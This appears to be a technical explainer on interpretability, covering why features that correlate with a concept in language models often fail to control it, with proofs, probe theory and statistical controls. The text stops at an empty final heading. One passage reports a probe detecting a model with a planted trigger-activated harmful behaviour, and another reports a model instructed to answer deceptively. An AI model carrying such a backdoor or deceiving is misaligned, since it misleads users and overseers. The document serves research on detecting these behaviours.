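# Why features that correlate with a concept often fail to control it

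## What it means for a feature to correlate with a concept and to control it

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. In language models, much of this work looks for features, which are internal quantities that rise and fall with a concept, such as "this statement is true" or "this text is positive". Researchers often then try to change the model's behaviour by removing or amplifying a feature they have found. They identify the feature by its correlation with the concept, but even when that correlation is strong, intervening on the feature often has a weak or unexpected effect.

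*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that association data generally cannot determine the effect of an edit, and gives a small example. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, continues the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An importance score, computed from the model's activity across many prompts, identified 39 features that tracked how confidently the model named a country's language. Removing the top-ranked feature changed the probability to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, which means that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer, although this edit moved the model's internal state only a quarter as far. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, under a rule that admitted only cases in their favour, so it illustrates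 the problem but doesn't show how common it is. On two companion prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, removing the 23rd-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but the shifts were only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

### Where features sit in a model

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and holds a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its state after layer ℓ as

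h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to ℓ.

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, attention carries information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. The model converts the final residual stream at the last token into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as those for "True" and "False", because it reveals shifts too small to change the answer.

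An activation is the set of numbers at one point in this process for one input. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. According to Barez and colleagues, neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers now work with directions instead. A direction is a vector in activation space that can combine any number of units.

Researchers can find thousands of candidates for such directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of values z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as a sum, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with a fixed direction d for each entry. An entry, together with its value and decoder direction, is called a latent; the features in the Turkish example were latents. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation.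 The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of latents. The formula doesn't include the model's output, so training can keep a latent that helps describe activations even if later layers don't respond to it.

Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. Below, the word also covers structures that have only been shown to predict a concept, because most of the relevant experiments start with these.

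### Measuring an association and measuring an effect

Researchers usually read a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h and uses the result to decide whether the concept is present. A probe's quality is often reported as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another way to get a direction, which takes less computation, is the mean difference: the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

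A high detection score can be easy to get. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on a model with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The experimenters took the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. That is enough for an alarm, but it does not show that the direction drives the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's explanation for the score is that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

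To measure an effect, one has to change something and let the rest of the model run:

- Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Zero-ablation sets a latent's value to zero, so that h becomes h − z_j d_j. Mean-ablation sets it to its average, which removes only the variation. Resample ablation inserts the value from another, randomly chosen input.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, where the two inputs differ in the concept, and records how far the output moves.
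- Steering adds a multiple of a direction, h + αv, with α setting the strength.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so a careful edit keeps the part of the activation that the SAE missed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) points out that otherwise the measured effect mixes the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

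Running thousands of ablations is slow, but their effects can be estimated from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying the planned edit by the gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the attribution, a first-order estimate of the effect. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every latent. In the Turkish example, the estimates for the two features were 0.012 and 0.224, and the real effects were 0.015 and 0.201, in standardised units of log-probability. Over four models, Guo and colleagues found that the attribution had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe scored so low partly because it read only the final token. It therefore predicted no change for latents that were inactive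 there, and each such prediction counted as a miss.

The forecast is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, and it fails for large edits. When Guo and colleagues ablated ten top-ranked latents together on the Italian prompt, the individual forecasts summed to a rise of 0.176, but the actual change was a fall of 0.142.

### Decodable, used, controllable

Saying that a model "has a feature for" a concept can mean three different things. The concept may be decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The model may use the feature, meaning that its output depends on the feature in ordinary operation. The feature may be controllable, meaning that editing it changes the model's behaviour as intended without too many side effects.

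A concept can be decoded from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, because later layers may not depend on the direction that represents it. A feature that the model does use may still not give useful control, because removing one input to a decision doesn't by itself produce the desired decision.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by alignment with an existing truth probe's direction and, separately, by the gradient of the model's True/False margin. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 such latents flipped 27%. Ablating 16 that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, ablating the shared latents flipped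 12% and ablating the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only latents have a weak effect rather than none. Although the shared latents affect the output, ablating them did not restore honesty. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy did not rise from its starting level of 40%.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared decoding with behaviour in eight models. The task was to name the relation between two shapes in a technical drawing, such as parallel or tangent, from a text listing of their coordinates. Linear probes scored about 0.7, where chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Part of the shortfall came from a preference for particular answer words, but correcting for it raised the best score only to 0.38. In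 three of the models, Liang and colleagues then steered along the mean difference between unrelated and parallel shapes. At the highest strength, this turned at most 7% of answers into "parallel", no better than random directions. They tried only one answer format and two such directions, so a better edit may exist.

A feature can also control the output even if the model does not ordinarily use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and co-workers in which the patched direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no path to the output with a part that could change the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model does not use on its own. A successful edit therefore does not show how the model reaches its answers without the edit.

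Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate what evidence each claim needs. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then the feature has an effect on the tested prompts, but this doesn't guarantee an effect on new attempts to get around the refusal. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, sets a concrete standard for control. After an edit that raises the encoded height of a mug, the robot should move as if the mug were higher.

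### Amnesic probing

Doubts about probes are older than SAEs. By 2019 Hewitt and Liang had shown that a probe can sometimes succeed on meaningless labels. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether removing the information a probe had found would change the behaviour of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common class. They then passed the cleaned activations to the layer that predicts words.

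BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy before any information was removed. Probes could read a word's broad part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes could also tell where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal, though six properties are too few for a strong test. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

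For one property, the method deleted 738 of the 768 directions in an activation, and deleting as many random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of them. They then deleted only one mean-difference direction per class. Removing detailed part-of-speech information this way lowered word prediction accuracy from 94% to 65%, compared with 15% under the original method, and random deletion had little effect. The conclusion that BERT uses grammar still holds, but the effect is smaller than the original results implied. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise removal method, adds that the effect of removing part of speech is concentrated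 in layer 11 of BERT's 12, whereas probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers.

### Candidate explanations

A feature could correlate strongly with a concept but have little control over it for several reasons. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept on a finite set of prompts by chance. The correlation could also come from confounding, since, as Joshi and colleagues note, an earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both the activations and the behaviour they seem to predict. Or the probe may find the wrong direction, because it can use any activation values that help it classify, and later layers may not use those values.

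The model may also use a feature even though ablating it has little effect. One possible reason is redundancy, where other features carry the same information. Another is self-repair, where later components change their outputs in response to the ablation and offset part of the damage.

The edit itself may be too weak, so strong that it pushes activations outside their normal range, or made at the wrong token or layer. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to edit. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but the effect of intervening was concentrated around layer 5.

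## Proofs that association does not fix the effect of an intervention

A feature can track a concept perfectly and still have no effect on the output, even with unlimited data and an exact edit. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show how this happens, and a proof extends the result to a wide class of functions.

### Two networks with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the second always has the same value as the first. The activation is then H = (X, X), where X varies from prompt to prompt. Later layers use only the second neuron, so the output is F = x₂. The first neuron correlates perfectly with the output, and regressing the output on it gives a slope of 1. Raising the first neuron by 1 while leaving the second unchanged has no effect on the output, although the slope would predict an increase of 1. The example comes from Guo and colleagues. An SAE can produce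 something similar when it spreads one concept over several latents that tend to be active together.

In the second network, neuron one holds a signal s plus some noise d, and neuron two holds only the noise. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because (s + d) − d = s. Suppose later layers add the two neurons. Steering along the probe's direction raises neuron one by 1 and lowers neuron two by 1, so the sum stays the same.

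The mean difference works better here. Suppose the signal is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the noise is unrelated to the signal. Neuron two then has the same average in both cases, so the mean difference is (1, 0), and adding it raises the sum by 1.

This advantage depends on what the later layers compute. If they subtracted neuron two from neuron one, as the probe does, steering along (1, −1) would raise the output by 2, while steering along the mean difference would raise it by 1. If they used neuron two alone, steering along the mean difference would have no effect.

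### Filters and patterns

The noise-cancelling probe comes from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on many measurement channels at once. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading the weights as a map of where the brain does something, because a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In their version, the first channel records a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels equally strong weights, although the second contains none of the brain signal.

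Filters and patterns are vectors that are easy to confuse. A filter w, such as a probe, extracts a signal from the data x by computing ŝ = w·x. A pattern a describes how the signal shows up in the data, with x = aŝ + noise. A good filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so its weights depend on the noise as well as the signal.

A simple formula converts a filter into its pattern. For a single signal,

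a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. This amounts to taking the covariance of each channel with the probe's own output and rescaling. In the two-neuron network the probe's output is s. Neuron one varies with s and neuron two does not, so the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0), which is the mean difference.

The agreement holds generally for the most common linear probes. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a least-squares classifier, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label, which with two classes is proportional to the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) derives the same result for language-model activations before testing directions that lie between the two.

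Filters can differ greatly from patterns. In one example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their first channel, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label. The second channel has the same average in both classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. The best classifier therefore gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal. Classifier weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, depending on how the training penalised large weights. After the weights were converted to patterns, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.99. The unconverted weights were consistently large in one corner of the channel grid where there was no signal.

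A pattern shows where a signal is present, which is what a brain-imaging researcher wants to know. Someone editing a network also needs to know which of those places the later layers use. In the network with the copied neuron, the pattern is (1, 1). Steering along the whole pattern works because it moves both neurons together, as natural prompts do. Editing neuron one alone still does nothing, despite its large entry in the pattern. Experiments with SAEs usually edit latents one at a time or in small groups, so the edits can fail in this way even when every edited latent carries the concept.

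### What natural prompts leave undetermined

In the noise-cancelling network, a researcher could find out what the later layers compute by recording the output alongside the two neurons. The neurons vary separately, so a regression on both would recover the right weights. With the copied neuron, a network that uses neuron one gives the same output on every natural prompt as a network that uses neuron two, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart however many recordings they made.

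In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. An observer cannot tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. Whether the difference can be found therefore depends on what the observer can do to the filings.

To apply the idea to language models, Guo and colleagues first define the effect that they want to know. They write H for the model's activations at one layer, covering every token position after the first, and F(H) for the log-probability of the correct answer. For an intervention that adds an edit Δ(H), the attribution is

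α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient and E stands for the average over prompts. For the copied neuron, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so α = 0.

They then use an association to predict the same effect. For each latent, they compute a score, the product of the final token's activation and the latent's decoder direction, and fit a line that predicts the model's output from this score. The slope, β, is the probe coefficient. The probe-implied change, ρ, is β times the average change that an edit makes to the score. It equals β for steering by one unit along the decoder direction and 1 for the copied neuron.

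This probe predicts the model's own output, whereas most probes predict a label such as "true" or "positive". This should make the association a better guide to the edit's effect, since the probe is fitted to the same quantity that the edit is meant to change. The results also apply to simpler scores, because for a fixed feature and target, a correlation or a difference in class averages gives the same coefficient after rescaling.

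Their Proposition 1 generalises the copied neuron. In that example, all natural activations lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Adding t(x₁ − x₂) to the output function F = x₂, where t is any number, does not change the output on any natural prompt, because the added term is zero on that line. But raising x₁ alone by 1 now changes the output by t. The natural data are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

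In a real model, the line becomes a larger space V, which contains every combination of the differences between natural activations. Let ζ be a vector perpendicular to V, and let x* be one natural activation. The function

F(x) + ζ · (x − x*)

agrees with F on all natural inputs, but the attribution of an edit changes by ζ · ū, where ū is the average edit. If ū points even slightly outside V, a suitable ζ can give the attribution any value. Correlations, rank tests, class averages, probe coefficients and importance scores would all be the same for both functions, because all of them depend only on natural activations and outputs. The effect of the full edit shifts by the same amount as its first-order estimate, so the linear approximation is not to blame. Assuming that the function is smooth doesn't help either, since the added term is a straight line.

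The proposition concerns only what observation alone can determine, within a class of functions where adding a linear term to any member gives another member. A trained transformer is one particular function, and the altered versions in the proof need not resemble anything that training would produce. Stronger assumptions about the function might rule them out. A researcher with access to the weights doesn't need those assumptions, because the weights determine the gradient. Associations and effects could still agree in most cases in actual models, even though association doesn't guarantee it.

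The argument also needs an edit that goes outside V. When Guo and colleagues checked this, over 99.9% of a typical steering edit, measured by length, lay outside the span of the activations they had observed. But they had sorted their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length, and no group in the evaluation data had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, and these models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every token position, so almost any edit would fall outside the span. The 99.9% figure therefore shows that their own observations could not determine the effects. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, and if natural activations varied in every direction, the construction in the proof would no longer work.

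### Three reasons why a probe's forecast can be wrong

Even where observation leaves the effect open, one can ask why a particular probe misses it. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues splits the error exactly:

ρ − α = curvature + omitted variable − edit–gradient covariance.

The curvature term, which they call the Stein residual, arises because a regression slope describes differences between whole prompts, while a gradient describes a small change to one prompt. Suppose that an activation is either −1 or 1 and that the output is x³. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both of them. The slope can also overstate the gradient. If an SAE latent is active on prompts where the model is sure of the answer and inactive where it is not, the slope is steep, but a small nudge on any one prompt might barely change the answer's probability. The term disappears if the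 output is a linear function of the activations, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with variation in every direction, but neither condition holds exactly in a language model.

The omitted-variable term arises when the edit changes something different from what normally changes with the probe's score. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because the air pressure stays the same. This term is the only source of error in the copied-neuron example. The same is true of steering along (1, −1) in the noise-cancelling network, where the regression predicts a rise of 2 but the actual change is 0.

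With SAEs, the term often arises because the probe reads only the final token, so it misses the whole effect of ablating a latent that is active only earlier, for instance on the word "Turkey". This has little to do with copies, but near-copies are also common. Guo and colleagues estimated how well the rest of the activation predicts a selected latent's score, and their figures imply that it typically accounts for roughly 99% of the variation.

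Steering along a probe's pattern makes the omitted-variable term zero, because the pattern is by definition the combination of changes that accompanies a change in the probe's score. In theory, this makes the mean difference better for steering than the probe direction, although the curvature error can remain.

The edit–gradient covariance matters only when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does for ablation. For example, a rarely active latent may be active mainly on prompts where the output is sensitive to it. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient would then underestimate the effect of ablating it. In the models tested, the covariance was larger in magnitude than the product of the averages for between 17% and 52% of zero-ablations, and including it reversed the sign of the attribution for between 4% and 26%.

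The toy example that Guo and colleagues give for this term also shows a weakness in their theorem's measure of error, which compares a probe's prediction with the first-order effect of an intervention instead of its actual effect. A latent x is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. The gradient is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the attribution of removing the latent is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. The probe's prediction is −½. Removing the latent actually takes the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −½, so the probe is right and the gradient estimate is off by a factor of two. Experiments are needed to determine whether the first-order effect is closer than the probe's prediction to the actual effect in a language model.

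### How large the errors are in language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, languages, birthplaces and occupations, giving antonyms, finding the last letter of a word, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. Their main selection method was FDFI, the importance score behind the Turkish example. It fits a regression that predicts the output from the latents, then divides the credit among latents that are correlated with one another.

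| Model | Latent–task pairs | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Sign of ablation effect right: gradient | Sign of ablation effect right: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe typically overstated the first-order effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 40. Curvature and omitted variables both contributed, each with a median size of about 40% to 90% of the coefficient.

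Part of this gap could be an artefact of small samples, because a slope fitted to few prompts is noisy and will often be too large. Guo and colleagues simulated the ratios that would result if the true coefficient equalled the attribution and only noise separated them. The median ratio would then have been about 7% to 23%, depending on the model. In every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were above the observed one, so noise alone does not explain the overall gap. The evidence for individual latents is weaker, since the gap was individually statistically significant in only 227 of the 756 pairs.

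The direction of the steering effects is even less clear. The attribution and the coefficient had opposite signs for 22–36% of pairs, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs. For steering, the safer conclusion is that the probe badly misestimates the size of the effect and gives the wrong direction in a minority of cases.

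The table's low sign scores for ablation exaggerate how misleading a probe is, because they count every prediction of no change as a miss. Guo and colleagues' counts for the same latents allow a fairer comparison. The probe and the attribution both predicted a non-negligible change in 331 of the 756 pairs, and the predicted directions matched in 217 of those, or about two thirds.

Giving the probe access to every token position fixes most of its failures to detect edits to earlier tokens, but its forecasts still differ from the attribution. When the latent's score was averaged over the prompt, the share of pairs for which the probe did not respond to the edit fell from 9–53% to at most 2%. The new forecasts still overstated the attribution by a factor of about three to ten. They also had the opposite sign in 17–54% of cases, more often than before on the three larger models.

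The coefficient also depends on which other predictors are in the regression. When Guo and colleagues added the latent's scores at other positions, the coefficient for the final position changed sign in 108 of 361 cases, although the effect of the edit was the same. This kind of association therefore depends on the researcher's choice of predictors as well as on the latent.

The gradient's success at predicting ablations is the stronger result, because a first-order estimate is not guaranteed to hold for an edit as large as removing a latent entirely. The gradient's average error was about 2 to 36 times smaller than the probe's. It was worse at distinguishing large effects from small ones on the Gemma models, where the average within-task correlation between predicted and actual effects was just under 0.6, compared with more than 0.9 on GPT-2 and Llama.

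### Choosing latents, and edits large enough to matter

If association is a poor guide to effect, researchers who rely on it may choose the wrong latents. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task by each of six rules, removed the latents in each set together, and measured how much the answer's log-probability changed on prompts not used for the attribution-based selection. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe coefficient. In 24 of the 28, they also had a larger average effect than those chosen by the difference in class averages.

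FDFI was the strongest of the association methods. Attribution beat it in 23 of the 28 combinations, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect, by 0.21 standard deviations of the log-probability. On the other three models, attribution led by between 0.21 and 1.38. The uncertainty interval for the overall difference, which allows for the choice of tasks, is −0.18 to 1.44. This includes zero, so a good association method may do about as well as attribution for this purpose. However, FDFI had more data: it used the large selection set, while attribution used at most 200 prompts per task.

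The test favors attribution because the attribution rule picks the set with the largest predicted effect on the answer's log-probability, which is the same quantity the experiment measures. A large effect counts as a success even if it makes the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their main results, though before running it.

For steering, the usefulness of the gradient depends on the strength of the edit. With steps of a quarter of a standard deviation of the latent's score, attribution had the right sign for all 380 latents tested, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was 1.00. This is close to what calculus guarantees for such small changes, since the median change in the answer's probability was less than 0.1%. The result is therefore better evidence that the gradients were computed correctly than that they are useful.

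Edits that change behaviour are much larger. Guo and colleagues steered each latent by the highest activation it reached on the evaluation prompts. For latents chosen by FDFI, the forecast still had the right sign in at least about 95% of cases, but it missed the real effect by more than half the forecast's own size in 4–24% of cases. At five times that strength, it missed by that much in 65–74% of cases. The stronger edit changed the first token of the model's answer in 30–68% of trials, and the weaker one in 5–22%, so the forecast was less reliable at the strength that changed answers more often.

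Attribution also became less useful for ranking latents as steering grew stronger. At a step of one standard deviation, it identified the latent with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task. At the highest natural activation it did so in 16, and at five times that level in 5, where random choice would be expected to succeed in about 3. Neither the FDFI score nor the probe coefficient succeeded in more than 4 at any strength. At the strongest setting, attribution was still closer than the probe coefficient to the size of the real effect for at least 95% of latents, but it was of little help in deciding which latent to steer.

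## Tests against chance: how many features would correlate anyway

A latent can correlate with a concept without controlling it, even when researchers measure the correlation perfectly. In practice, they estimate correlations for tens of thousands of latents at once from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so some latents also correlate with the concept by chance.

### The arithmetic of a large search

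Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, none of them related to the concept. A researcher accepts a latent if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that an unrelated latent would correlate this strongly with the concept less than 5% of the time. About 819 latents, or 5%, will pass. More data does not reduce this number. It only lowers the correlation a latent needs to pass, from about 0.14 with 200 examples to 0.03 with 4,000.

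Researchers often keep only the highest-scoring latents, so they also need to know how high a score chance can produce. With n examples, the measured correlation of an unrelated latent varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability that it lies more than t standard deviations above zero falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). Each of m latents can correlate positively or negatively, so there are 2m ways to get an extreme value. Setting 2m · exp(−t²/2) equal to 1 and converting t back into a correlation gives

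largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln(2m) / n).

For 16,384 latents, the formula puts the largest correlation expected by chance at 0.32 with 200 examples and 0.07 with 4,000. These values are slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives typical values of about 0.29 and 0.065. A top latent with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore about what noise alone would produce in a study with 200 examples, but far above what it would produce with 4,000.

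These figures assume that measured correlations follow a bell curve and that both the latents and the examples are independent. SAE data fit none of these assumptions well. Suppose a latent is either on or off, and half of 200 examples contain the concept. If the latent is on for only three examples, it can never pass the 5% test, even if all three contain the concept. If it is on for four, it passes whenever all four contain the concept or all four lack it, which happens by chance about 12% of the time. The number of false positives therefore depends on how often the latents are active.

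Correlated latents tend to pass or fail together. The average number of false positives is still 819, but the number in any one study can be much higher or lower. The largest chance correlation changes less, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the 16,384 latents behaved like 1,000 independent ones, the formula would give 0.28 instead of 0.32.

Dependence between examples can do more damage, since 200 sentences from a handful of articles carry much less information than 200 unrelated sentences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes 600 SAE features, each selected for its strong association with a particular token. At least 118 of them were associated with the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text used for selection, always in the same article, and never in the text set aside for testing.

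### Inflated winners, corrections and fresh data

Choosing the highest-scoring latent from a search also tends to overstate its correlation with the concept, even when the two really are related. Suppose that 100 latents each have a true correlation of 0.2 with the concept. With 200 examples, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 0.37 if the errors are independent. On new examples, its expected score is 0.2.

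The Bonferroni correction, the oldest remedy for false positives, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.000003. To pass, a latent needs a correlation of about 0.32 if there are 200 examples, or 0.07 if there are 4,000. The probability of accepting any unrelated latents is at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted latents. A researcher chooses a limit q, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than kq/m, where m is the number of latents tested. The first k latents pass. If q is 5% and 1,000 latents pass, the effective threshold is about 0.003, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's. The limit on the false discovery rate is guaranteed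 for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

Neither correction removes the inflation in the top-scoring latent's score. Removing it requires fresh data, so researchers can choose a latent on one set of examples and measure it on another, where an ordinary 5% test is valid for that single latent. The two sets should come from different documents, because otherwise a coincidence in one article could affect both.

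Brain-imaging researchers know the drawbacks of correcting for multiple tests well, because they test thousands of locations at once. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that strict thresholds hide real effects, and that a result below the threshold does not show that the effect is zero. In one of their examples, a corrected map showed activity in a single region on the right side of the brain. When they also displayed the weaker results, a similar response appeared on the left.

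### Networks that have learned nothing

The best-known example of what happens without a correction also comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found locations in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with language models. The experimenters gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested the main directions of variation at each layer for correlation with sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction, but the experimenters do not expect them to remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

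Probes on the same random network also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than guessing, which is harder to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words were in it. A probe can use this to learn the real association between "awful" and negative reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

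To separate what a network has learned from what its input already contains, one can train the same probe on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the original. If b out of B copies do, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so the lowest possible value with 100 copies is 0.0099. On 1,000 review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of a trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. The gap between the trained network and the copies did widen in later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment.

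Results differed for other properties. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. For geography, the experimenters used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. They kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly ahead of the random ones. Most of the geographical information that a probe finds in this model is therefore already in the word vectors.

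In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which keep the network unchanged but randomise the labels. Each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network's training gave it no information about these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about what the network represents.

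SAEs need a similar check. Researchers often judge them by asking a language model to explain each latent from text that activates it, then testing whether the explanation helps a model recognise the activating words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of those models. In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when they replaced the input with fresh noise at every position, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

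Latents in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A latent that detects a single word is easy to explain, which helps account for the high scores. The smallest models were an exception, since their random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, but their result shows that a good explanation score is not evidence that the model learned the feature, let alone uses it.

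In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They trained these SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for how well a few latents could identify a concept, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

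On a test of targeted edits, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found directions that the model itself uses, even though the edit is a real intervention. None of these SAEs was entirely random, however, because training still adjusted whatever the experimenters had not fixed, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. The results suggest that an SAE can perform well on this test with a partly random dictionary if the rest of it is trained.

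### Knockoffs and the latents that fail

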